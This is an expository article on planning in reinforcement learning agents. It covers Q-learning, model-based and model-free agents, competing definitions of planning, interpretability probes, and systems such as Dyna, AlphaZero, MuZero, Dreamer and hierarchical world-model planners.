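# Multi-step planning in reinforcement learning agents and how it is tested

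## Sequential decisions, delayed reward and two kinds of learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. Without being shown the correct action, the agent tries things, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. Game-playing programs and robot controllers are familiar examples. In most interesting tasks the reward comes late. A chess program may lose thirty moves after the exchange that decided the game, and working out which of its moves was responsible is called the credit assignment problem.

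One way to handle delayed reward is to plan, which roughly means predicting where several courses of action would lead and comparing them before acting. Some agents have a built-in procedure for this, and some that lack one still act as if they plan. Good performance alone does not show whether these agents plan, because an agent can succeed at a long task with little knowledge of how its environment works, and it can have that knowledge without using it to compare possible futures.

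### The decision problem

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s (for a board game, the position of every piece) and the agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ and the agent receives a reward r. The move from s to s′ is called a transition. Since chance may play a part, the process specifies a probability for each possible transition, P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

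The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the hundredth step counts for about 0.00003 of its undiscounted value, so for practical purposes the agent has no reason to pursue it. With γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps 37 per cent of its value. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that earns 1 point for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise has no reason to hurry, since every route out has the same return.

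A value function estimates the return to expect from a state, and it always refers to some policy, because what an agent can expect depends on what it will do next. Richard Bellman's equation, on which most of the field's methods rest, ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours. In words: under the best policy, the value of a state is the reward expected from the best action there, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In symbols, with R(s, a) for the expected reward:

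V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability. It is often convenient to give a value to each action as well as to each state. Q(s, a) is the expression inside the brackets, the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q values only has to take the action with the highest value in each state.

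The equation defines values in terms of other values, but it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. In a small world, one can find that solution by starting at the end and working back.

### Two corridors

One example is a world with a start state and two corridors. Turning left leads to square L1, a step forward leads to L2, and another step forward leaves the corridor and gives a reward of 10. Turning right leads to R1, and a step forward from there leaves the corridor and gives a reward of 8. Every other step gives no reward. The agent can only move forward inside a corridor, so its only decision is at the start, and the reward for it comes two or three steps later.

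With γ = 0.9, the last step on the left is worth 10, so L1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning left at the start is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. On the right, R1 is worth 8 and turning right is worth 7.2. Turning left is therefore better, but if γ were below 0.8, the shorter corridor on the right would be better. A state's value also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent chose left or right with equal probability, the start would be worth 7.65, the average of the two. If the floor were slippery, so that one left turn in five ended up at R1, turning left would be worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) = 7.92.

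All this arithmetic used the map. An agent dropped into the world without one has to get the numbers some other way, and Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic method. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × the highest Q in s′ ]

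The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the old estimate. The agent can apply the rule without knowing the transition probabilities, because it uses the next state it actually reached and its current estimate of how good that state is.

Suppose all entries start at zero. Because nothing in the corridors is random, α can be 1, so that each new estimate simply replaces the old one. The left corridor then fills in like this:

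| Walks down the left corridor | Forward from L2 | Forward from L1 | Left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The reward's value moves back one step per walk. On the first walk, the agent passes L1 before it has found any reward, so it has no value to pass back to that entry. On the second walk it steps from L1 into a square that has a value, and on the third the value reaches the start. The right corridor needs two walks, so it takes five in all for both entries at the start to be correct. With α = 0.5, which would suit rewards that varied at random, the entry for turning left would be about 1 after the third walk and would need many more walks to approach 8.1.

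The table also shows how such an agent can go wrong. If it happens to turn right on its first two walks, the entry for turning right is 7.2 and the entry for turning left is still 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry will then turn right forever and never find the 10. This is why the convergence proof in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state without limit. The proof also requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and a separate table entry for each state and action. Under those conditions the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any finite number of walks.

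A second agent keeps notes. It walks down each corridor once and records what follows each action: left from the start leads to L1, forward from L1 leads to L2, forward from L2 gives a reward of 10, and likewise on the right. These notes are a world model, since they predict the state and reward that follow each action. After these two walks, the agent can calculate the values without walking any further. Working backwards from the rewards, it gets 10, 9 and 8.1 on the left and 8 and 7.2 on the right, the same values that the first agent needed five walks to learn. It could instead work forwards from the start, simulating each route and comparing their discounted totals.

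### Where the line falls

The agent with the notebook is model-based and the one with the table of scores is model-free. The example is a little unfair to model-free agents, which can learn faster than this. Basic Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, but other model-free methods update several earlier steps at once and would credit the whole left corridor after a single walk.

The difference between the two kinds of agent shrinks further if a Q-learning agent stores its experience. Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of the agent's experience. Drawing cards from this deck according to certain rules defines an artificial decision process, and Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current Q values are exactly the optimal values for that process. As the deck grows, the artificial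 process comes to match the real one. In basic Q-learning the cards exist only in the proof, since the agent uses each experience once and discards it. But an agent could keep its cards and learn from them repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan point out that, in the limit, this amounts to calculating the best actions for the sample of the world it has seen, which is very close to what the second agent does with its notebook. They describe "more of a continuum" than a dichotomy between the two approaches.

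The two agents differ in the kind of information they have when they act. The notebook records where each action leads from each state, while the Q table contains only scores for those actions. The score of 8.1 for turning left reflects a path through L1 and L2 to a reward of 10, but the path can't be recovered from the score, because a shorter corridor with a smaller reward could have produced the same number.

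In background planning, an agent uses its model of the environment between decisions to compute a policy or value function, then acts from the stored result without searching. In decision-time planning, the agent chooses its present action by predicting and evaluating the outcomes of possible future actions. Researchers disagree about where exactly planning begins, but this difference in timing matters under any definition.

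*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses "model-free" for agents that lack an explicit world model, meaning that engineers didn't build one into the agent. A table of five numbers built without a world model doesn't contain one, but a large neural network that has learned from millions of steps may.

### Networks in place of tables

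Tables would be impractically large for most tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and no walls allows about 38 million arrangements of player and boxes, and each layout of walls has its own set. Modern agents therefore use a neural network that takes in the state, or as much of it as the agent can observe, and computes the action, the value or both. Experience in one state can then improve decisions in similar ones. However, the guarantee for table-based Q-learning no longer applies, and researchers cannot read what the network has learned as they would read entries in a table.

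Each layer of a neural network combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards, and passes on the results, called activations, which change with every input. An ordinary network starts afresh at each time step, while a recurrent network carries some of its activations over to the next, so it can retain information from earlier observations and perhaps continue an unfinished calculation. Researchers have closely studied one recurrent design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free network that runs several rounds of computation before each action. In the Sokoban-playing version that Bush and colleagues examined, each of three layers carries forward 32 numbers for every square of the board.

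Researchers use probes to find out what such numbers encode. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the agent will later step onto a particular square. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has a separate list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies the activations by each list of weights, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, which Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts among the method's basic limitations. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations but, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, not that the network depends on it when it decides.

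Researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations or weights, to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. One common form, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls activation patching, modifies or replaces activations and then lets the rest of the computation run. Another adds a vector to the activations, often the weights that a linear probe has learned for some answer, to push the network towards representing that answer. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts an activation as part of the mechanism behind a behaviour if intervening on it changes the network's prediction.

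Even a successful intervention does not prove that an agent plans. Suppose the corridor rewards changed from day to day and a sign at the start displayed them. A probe could probably read from a trained network which corridor had the larger reward, and changing the activations the probe used might well make the agent turn the other way. Both results would be equally consistent with an agent that simulates the two walks and compares them and with one that has learned to turn towards the larger number on the sign.

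### Same moves, different agents

In the plain corridors, both fully trained agents turn left every time, so a record of their moves could not distinguish them. The reward on the left is then cut from 10 to 1, and each agent is placed at L2 once so that it encounters the new reward. The agent with the notebook changes one line, recalculates before its next move, gets 0.81 for left against 7.2 for right, and turns right. The Q-learning agent has corrected its entry for L2, but its entry for turning left at the start is still 8.1. It walks down the left corridor twice more before that number falls. A model-based agent that reused its stored answers instead of recalculating would make the same mistake.

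With agents this small, we can tell which kind each one is by reading its program. A trained network has no part labelled "notebook" or "scores", and it may have learned something that is neither. If it makes good moves in a world that has not changed, it could be looking ahead or repeating moves that led to reward in the past.

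## What counts as planning

Reinforcement learning researchers use the word "planning" in at least three ways, and an agent that plans under one definition may not plan under another. Whether a network that makes good moves is planning therefore depends on both the definition and what happens inside the network.

### Three definitions

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define planning as any computational process that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a ..." for the environment the model describes. The model may list every possible outcome with its probability, or produce one outcome at a time, as a program that simulates dice would. By this definition, the agent with the notebook was planning when it calculated its values, but the Q-learning agent was not, because it learned only from steps it had actually taken.

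This definition doesn't specify when the computation happens, whether it deals with sequences of actions, or where the model came from. A network trained without a model would be planning if it had learned to predict its environment and used those predictions to improve its choices, but an observer can't tell from the network's design whether it does this.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, avoided this difficulty by looking only at behaviour. They named three properties that a planning agent should have. First, it should cope fairly easily with different situations, because a simple network will struggle to learn the value of every chess position, for example, while a planner can work out what it needs for the current one. Second, it should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value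 of every position. Third, it should do better when it has more time to compute, especially in tasks where it cannot undo a wrong move. Guez and colleagues reported all three in DRC, the recurrent network design they introduced. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same design, repeats this argument.

This is a loose definition. Guez and colleagues set no threshold for any of the properties, and they don't say that every agent with all three must be planning. The requirement about data is also strange in a behavioural definition because it concerns how the agent was trained, so two agents that act identically in every situation could differ in whether they meet it.

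Bush and colleagues, who studied the internals of a DRC network, needed a definition of planning that went beyond behaviour and did not assume a built-in model. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition does not specify how the agent makes these predictions. To test the first condition, researchers look for activations that correspond to future actions or their effects. For the second, they look for signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans. For the third, they must show that the plan causally affects what the agent does.

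Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's actions one to ten steps ahead from its activations. These probes did only modestly better than probes that saw the raw board. The activations contained something closer to a map of routes than to an ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues count the map as a plan, which seems reasonable, though it fits the word "sequence" only loosely.

Neuroscientists use a similar-sounding definition. In *Planning in the brain*, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) describe planning as "selecting an action or sequence of actions" according to how desirable the outcomes are. Bush and colleagues cite this as very close to their own view, but the wording is broader because it mentions neither a plan nor a prediction. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest expected return, which is a measure of how desirable the outcomes are, so on a literal reading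 it plans too. Neuroscientists presumably don't mean this. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* adopts the definition but adds that efficient planning needs some form of look-ahead because the outcomes may be distant. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) include prediction in the definition itself, saying that the planner mentally simulates the consequences of possible courses of action and selects the one with the highest expected value.

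The loose wording does little harm in neuroscience, where researchers mostly accept that people plan and want to know how. Mattar and Lengyel conclude that the data fit planning that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial", which roughly means that the brain follows selected possibilities one at a time, each a limited distance into the future. They also conclude that the data cannot yet settle the algorithm's finer details. For trained networks, it is still unclear whether they plan at all, and a definition that counts every Q table as planning does not help answer that question.

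### Planning before the decision and at the decision

Sutton and Barto's definition covers both background planning and decision-time planning. Their example of background planning is an agent called Dyna-Q. After each real step, Dyna-Q updates its Q table by the usual rule and records the step in a model. It then draws remembered steps from the model and applies the same rule to them as if it had just taken them. In a maze with 47 squares, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. An agent that used five remembered steps for every real one needed about five trips, and one that used fifty needed three.

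Dyna-Q chooses a move by looking up the action with the highest value in its table. Decision-time planning instead starts from the agent's current state and ends with a single action, and the agent usually discards the values it computed along the way. The simplest version predicts the next state for each available action and compares the stored values of those states, while a chess program may look dozens of moves ahead. Decision-time planning suits tasks that allow seconds or minutes for each decision, whereas an agent that must react quickly is generally better off planning beforehand. An agent can also combine the two by searching from the current state and storing the results for later.

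Bush and colleagues restrict their definition to decision-time planning. Under this definition, Dyna-Q does not plan if it uses its model only to fill in its table of action values, although Sutton and Barto present it as a planning agent.

The same distinction complicates the study of animals. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents in sequence the positions ahead on the paths it could take. Several theories treat this activity as planning at the moment of choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in people, simulation that supports planning can also occur when a reward arrives or during rest between trials. The review *Awake replay* favours the view that such activity in waking animals mainly supports learning for later use, with no direct role in guiding the present choice. A representation of a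 future path, even one that researchers can read clearly, could therefore belong to either kind of planning. It counts as decision-time planning only if it affects the decision that the animal or agent is about to make.

### Words that are easy to confuse with planning

Search, which means generating candidate solutions and checking them, is the usual way to plan in computer science, but other ways are conceivable. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes how a recurrent network could settle into a good sequence of actions while evaluating many possible futures in parallel. A program can also search without planning. For example, it could look through a library of old chess games for the current position and copy the move it finds there, which involves no prediction.

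An agent looks ahead when it represents a future move or its effect. It can do this without comparing options. For example, an agent that always takes the left of the two corridors might represent "then forward, then forward" in its activations without ever considering the corridor on the right.

An agent's behaviour is foresighted if an observer sees it act in a way that brings a later benefit. The trained Q-learning agent behaves with foresight when it passes up the nearer reward of 8 for the 10 at the end of the longer corridor. It learned a value estimate for each corridor over several earlier walks, and it uses only those two numbers when it chooses.

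"Goal-directed" has two meanings. In everyday use, it describes a system that keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach some result, which a thermostat does without predicting anything. Psychologists often use it in contrast to habit, to mean something close to model-based control.

### Five hard cases

Agents that sit near the edge of the concept bring out the differences between the definitions.

| Agent | Sutton and Barto | Guez and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
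|---|---|---|---|
| A complete table of optimal moves | Not when it acts, though computing the table may have been planning | No | No |
| A network that imitates a tree search almost perfectly | Not when it acts, unless it has learned a model and uses it | In part | Depends on what happens inside |
| An agent that trains in imagination, then acts by reflex | Yes, during training | In part | No |
| A fixed script of actions | No | No | No |
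| A language-model agent that writes a plan and ignores it | Yes, if it predicted outcomes in order to write the plan | Depends only on how well it acts | No, unless it follows some other plan |

A table that lists the best move for every position would do very well on a test of generalisation, although no position is new to it. It gains nothing from extra thinking time, and if it had to be learned from experience, it would need data on every position. But a flawless planner would not gain from extra time either, because it would have no mistakes to correct, so a test of thinking time can only detect planning in agents that sometimes fail.

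Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planning process "with near-perfect fidelity", and they clearly think it should not. Their own criteria give a less clear answer. If the network computes each move in one fixed pass, it lacks the ability to use more thinking time, which they elsewhere call essential to a planning algorithm. It may also have needed an enormous number of examples. For Bush and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the network learned to form and evaluate plans or learned a very large set of patterns that happen to produce the same moves.

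The agent that trains in imagination is Dyna-Q after training. It probably learned from little data and may or may not handle new situations well, but extra time to choose an action does not improve its choice.

All three definitions exclude a fixed script, though a script comes closer to meeting Bush and colleagues' definition than the table suggests. Suppose a robot stores a list of twenty movements that someone else chose, and carries them out in order. The list represents future actions, a probe could read it, and an intervention that altered it would change what the robot does. The robot fails to meet the definition only because it never evaluates the list by predicting where the movements lead.

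The agent that ignores its own plan is a program built on a language model. It writes out the steps it intends to take and then does something else. A list of steps is a crude policy. If the program arrived at the list by predicting what each step would lead to, this counts as planning under Sutton and Barto's definition, read literally, because the definition does not require the agent to follow the policy. Bush and colleagues would say that this plan did not guide the agent. The agent could still be forming and following a different plan that never appears in the text.

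### Is behaviour enough?

Behind these verdicts is a disagreement about why anyone would want the word. The case for a purely behavioural definition can be put like this:

1. Planning matters because of what it allows an agent to do, which is to act well in unfamiliar situations where results come late.
2. Two agents that act identically in every situation are equally able to do this.
3. A definition of planning should not separate agents that are equal in everything that makes planning matter.
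4. So whether an agent plans should depend only on how it behaves.

Nobody can observe an agent in every situation. Even Sokoban has far too many positions, so the tests that show near-perfect imitation cover only a tiny fraction of them. Two agents that behave identically in the tests may still differ in other positions.

A defender of the argument can answer that no network could store a separate move for each situation, so one that does well on thousands of new levels must be working something out. This is a good point, and researchers reason similarly about people. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants never saw the same map twice, so model-free learning is an unlikely explanation for their success, since it would have required a long learning phase. The study does not identify the algorithm they used instead.

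The inference is weaker for a trained network. The DRC agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained on 250 million steps of Sokoban, long enough for a network to learn rules that carry over to new levels, such as never pushing a box into a corner that has no target. Following this rule avoids an irreversible mistake on any level without simulating the future. A large enough collection of such rules might produce behavior that looks a lot like planning.

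Planning is also hard to identify in studies of human choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues call it "inherently unobservable" and explain that researchers mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices. In one widely used task with two successive choices, some researchers have argued that behaviour that looks model-based could come from a more sophisticated kind of model-free learning, while others have argued that people whose behaviour looks model-free could be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works.

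The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing:

1. Two agents can act alike in every situation that anyone has tested and still compute their actions differently.
2. The way an agent computes its actions determines what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.
3. One reason to ask whether an agent plans is to predict what it will do there.
4. So a definition of planning should refer to how the agent computes its actions.

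In the corridor example, when the reward on the left fell, only the agent that recalculated from its notebook changed direction at once. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* makes the general point that a system that stores values in a look-up table cannot adjust its policy to a change until it has directly experienced the long-term consequences. A planner can work out consequences it has never experienced by combining separate facts about its world. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post on the research by Bush and colleagues, applies this to Sokoban. An agent that has learned a search procedure should still form coherent plans on levels unlike those it trained on, whereas memorised heuristics may no longer apply.

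Knowing that an agent plans is not enough to predict its behaviour in a new situation, which also depends on whether its model is right about that situation. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, Dyna-Q learns the best route around a barrier, and after 3,000 steps a shorter route opens on the other side. The agent never switches to the shorter route, because its model doesn't contain it and further planning makes the agent less likely to explore and find it. An agent with good habits and no model may do better in an unfamiliar place than a planner with a bad model. This is a reason to study the mechanism in more detail, including what the model contains, rather than to ignore it.

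A behaviourist can also reply that any difference in new situations is a difference in behaviour, so researchers should test the agents there. With this reply, the behaviourist concedes much to the other side, because choosing situations that would separate a planner from a non-planner requires hypotheses about what each is computing.

Whether to call the complete table of optimal moves a planner is mostly a question of wording, because the table and a perfect planner will never differ as long as the game stays the same. For trained networks, the dispute is about evidence, and the mechanistic side has the better case. The three properties of Guez and colleagues are good reasons to suspect planning, but an agent that plans can lack one of them because it plays too well or needed too much training data. Guez and colleagues also treat the properties as evidence when they discuss their results.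 They conclude that their networks appear to have learned an approximate planning algorithm suited to the task, which is a claim about what the networks compute.

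## Planning with an explicit model

Some of the best-known agents with a world model use it for both background planning and decision-time planning, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Dyna: practice on remembered steps

Dyna-Q, which updates its Q table from remembered steps as well as real ones, belongs to a family of designs called Dyna. Sutton (1990) described two of them in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*.

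In the corridor example, the Q-learning agent needed three walks to learn the score for turning left. After one walk, a Dyna agent has a score of 10 for the last step, zeros elsewhere, and a record of the three steps it took. If it draws the L1-to-L2 step from this record, the usual update gives that step a score of 9. If it then draws the left turn at the start, that turn gets 8.1. Drawing at random wastes some updates, because updating the left turn changes nothing until the L1-to-L2 step has a score. On average, the agent needs six imagined updates to learn the score for turning left, and no more walks.

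Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting*, stressed that "no planning intervenes between perception and action", and accepted that a learned model would often be wrong. When it is wrong, the agent also trains on the model's incorrect predictions.

### AlphaZero: search before each move

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starts with a perfect model of its world, the rules of the game. It can't follow every line of play, so it chooses which ones to examine by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called its prior, and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1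 for a win.

The search builds a tree of possible positions, starting from the present one. It adds to the tree through hundreds of simulations, each with three stages:

1. From the present position, follow the move with the highest score at each turn until you reach a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add this position and run the network on it once, to get its value and the priors of its moves.
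3. Go back along the path and update two numbers for each move on it: the visit count N, and the average value Q of the positions that the search has reached through that move.

The score in the first stage is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where P is the move's prior, the total covers all moves from the same position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network thinks likely but the search has seldom tried.

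Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited one move 10 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.2. It has visited another move twice, with an average value of 0.4 and a prior of 0.7. The square root of the 12 total visits is 3.46, so the first move scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.46 / 11 = 0.56 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.7 × 3.46 / 3 = 1.21. The search follows the second move even though its average is lower. If that average stayed at 0.4, the search would choose the second move 16 times in a row before going back to the first.

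When the simulations are finished, the program chooses its real move according to the visit counts. The same counts train the network. After those 16 extra simulations, the two moves would have 10 and 18 visits, or 36 and 64 per cent of the total, whereas the network gave them priors of 0.2 and 0.7 (and gave the remaining 0.1 to moves that the search has not tried). Training shifts the priors towards the percentages from the search, and shifts the value towards the final result of the game, by reducing

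(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over the moves, where π is a move's share of the visits and p is its prior. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better visit shares for it to learn from. AlphaZero thus plans when it chooses a move and also stores the results in its network for later use.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games in which AlphaZero played itself. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended much more on examining the right ones.

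### MuZero: a model of what the search needs

Most environments don't come with a rulebook. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model and searches with that. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they trained together:

- The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
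- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (the priors) and a value.

MuZero looks three moves ahead by running its representation function once on what it has observed and its dynamics function three times, once for each imagined action. Its search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. The search's exploration coefficient grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

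The search calculates Q from predicted rewards and values, takes P from the predicted policy, and uses nothing else about a position, so the model does not have to predict what the agent will see. If the model predicts the rewards, values and policy correctly for every sequence of actions, the search will choose the same moves as it would with a perfect simulator. In a video game, the model can ignore scenery that never affects the score.

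To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of real play and gave it the next five actions the agent had taken. At each step they compared the predicted reward with the real one and the predicted policy with the visit counts from the search. They compared each predicted value with the final result in board games, and with the next ten rewards plus an estimate of the rest in Atari video games. They did not compare the hidden state with the next screen.

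MuZero therefore has a world model by design, but its hidden states need not resemble the game's real states. It might be as hard to tell from the model what the agent has learned about the game as it is from a model-free network. Training also checks the model only on actions the agent took. MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position, but further down the tree the search could in principle consider an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

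In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. It had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules, even when given up to ten seconds per move. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the best earlier agent and a model-free one, in 42 of 57 games. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with one simulation, which means following the policy without searching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later work in the same style on learning from less data or from fixed records, on environments that involve chance, and on complex sets of actions.

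### Training in imagination or replanning at every step

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, applies Dyna's idea to neural networks. The agent learns a recurrent world model from recorded experience. It then starts the model from recorded states, lets its policy choose actions inside the model for several steps, and uses the imagined rewards to improve the policy and value function. When it acts in the real environment, it runs the policy without searching. DreamerV3 (2023) and Dreamer 4 (2025) train their policies entirely inside the learned model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, credits them with strong performance across diverse control tasks.

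In model-predictive control, the agent plans when it has to act. It searches for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome, carries out the first action, observes what happened, and searches again from there. Many versions carry out several actions before replanning, to save time. A common search method is the cross-entropy method, in which the agent draws a few hundred random sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best tenth or so, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

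The agent has to decide how far ahead to look. In the corridors, an agent that looked only two steps ahead would find the reward of 8 on the right but miss the 10 on the left, which arrives on the third step, so it would turn right. A value function can fix this by estimating the reward available after the last predicted step. If it assigns L2 a value of 10, then two steps to the left are worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the agent turns left. TD-MPC (2022) combines model-predictive control with a learned value function in this way.

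Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that agents planning at decision time often adapt quickly to new situations but may struggle when rewards are rare or the task needs long-term reasoning. Agents that use a model only for training often need less real experience, but their policies can fail in situations unlike those they trained on.

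### How small errors grow

To predict many steps ahead, a model has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, so a model that is very accurate over one step can be useless over a hundred. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99 and a single mistake spoils the rest of the sequence, a 10-step prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, a 50-step prediction 61 per cent, and a 100-step prediction 37 per cent. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, the figures are 60, 8 and 0.6 per cent. Real errors vary in size and sometimes cancel out, so these figures are only a rough guide.

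Measurements of a robot model show the same tendency. The model page *vjepa2-hwm* on Hugging Face, which describes a developer's reproduction of a two-level planner, compares two ways of predicting how a recorded scene will look 3.5 seconds later. A model that made a single long jump had an average error of 0.382, and one that chained short steps had an average error of 0.498. The long-jump model was also better at a quarter of a second, the shortest interval tested, where there should be little or nothing to chain, so accumulated error is probably not the whole explanation.

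Search makes model errors more harmful. A planner looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, and a sequence can look good because the model is wrong about it. If the model mistakenly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, a thorough search is likely to find that route and choose it.

Frequent replanning helps because each new observation corrects the starting point, but the agent may still need to look a long way ahead to choose its first action. Hierarchical planners try to shorten the chain of predictions by first choosing a few intermediate states and then working out the actions between them. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, ID-WM, which uses two models. The high-level model takes the current state and a list of random numbers, and outputs a state that the agent could reach within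 25 steps. Different random numbers produce different reachable states, so the planner can search over the numbers as if they were actions. It looks for a sequence of five such states that ends close to the goal, and penalizes extreme numbers because they tend to produce impossible jumps between states. The low-level model predicts the effect of ordinary actions, and the agent uses it to find movements that lead to each intermediate state in turn. The agent then replans from wherever it has ended up.

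In the PushT task, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The table gives success rates for agents that planned from images. The single-level planner used the same model that ID-WM used for its low level, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the hierarchy. HWM is another hierarchical planner. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description because its code was not available.

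| Distance to the goal | Single-level planner | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

Zhou and colleagues also report a gain of 135 per cent over single-level model-predictive control in six tests where the agents received positions and angles instead of images. The tests were a medium-sized maze, two rooms joined by a door, and four versions of PushT, with a fixed or random goal and with or without extra training data. On average, ID-WM succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the single-level planner 41 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from one difficult task, PushT, where the single-level planner succeeded at most 21 per cent of the time and ID-WM at least 77 per cent. In the maze, the scores were 99 and 97 per cent.

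The hierarchical planner took 53 seconds per goal against the single-level planner's 17, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether the extra time explained its success. They let the single-level planner replan three times as often. Its success rate with random goals rose from 21 to 28 per cent, still far below ID-WM's 77. They conclude that the single-level planner is limited by accumulated error, not too little search. The test makes extra time an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out too little search, because the single-level planner still considered the same number of candidate sequences each time it planned. Finding a good long sequence among a few hundred random ones is hard even with a perfect model.

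### Language models as training worlds

The term "world model" is now used well beyond reinforcement learning. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts current systems into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states of the world; and planners, which output actions. A planner in this sense is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call an agent. The Qwen Team's Qwen-AgentWorld is a simulator for agents that work through text. Given the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, such as a command typed into a terminal, it predicts the text the environment would return. The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven domains, including terminals, web search and phone apps.

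On the team's own benchmark, the larger version of the simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 for prediction quality, slightly more than any other model tested, and no model reached 40 on web search. The simulator was still useful for training despite its flawed predictions. The team used it to generate fictional worlds, with search results and web pages, and trained a search agent entirely inside them. On real search tasks, the agent's score for finding the right facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same agent reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine, in a comparison covering the first 60 training steps.

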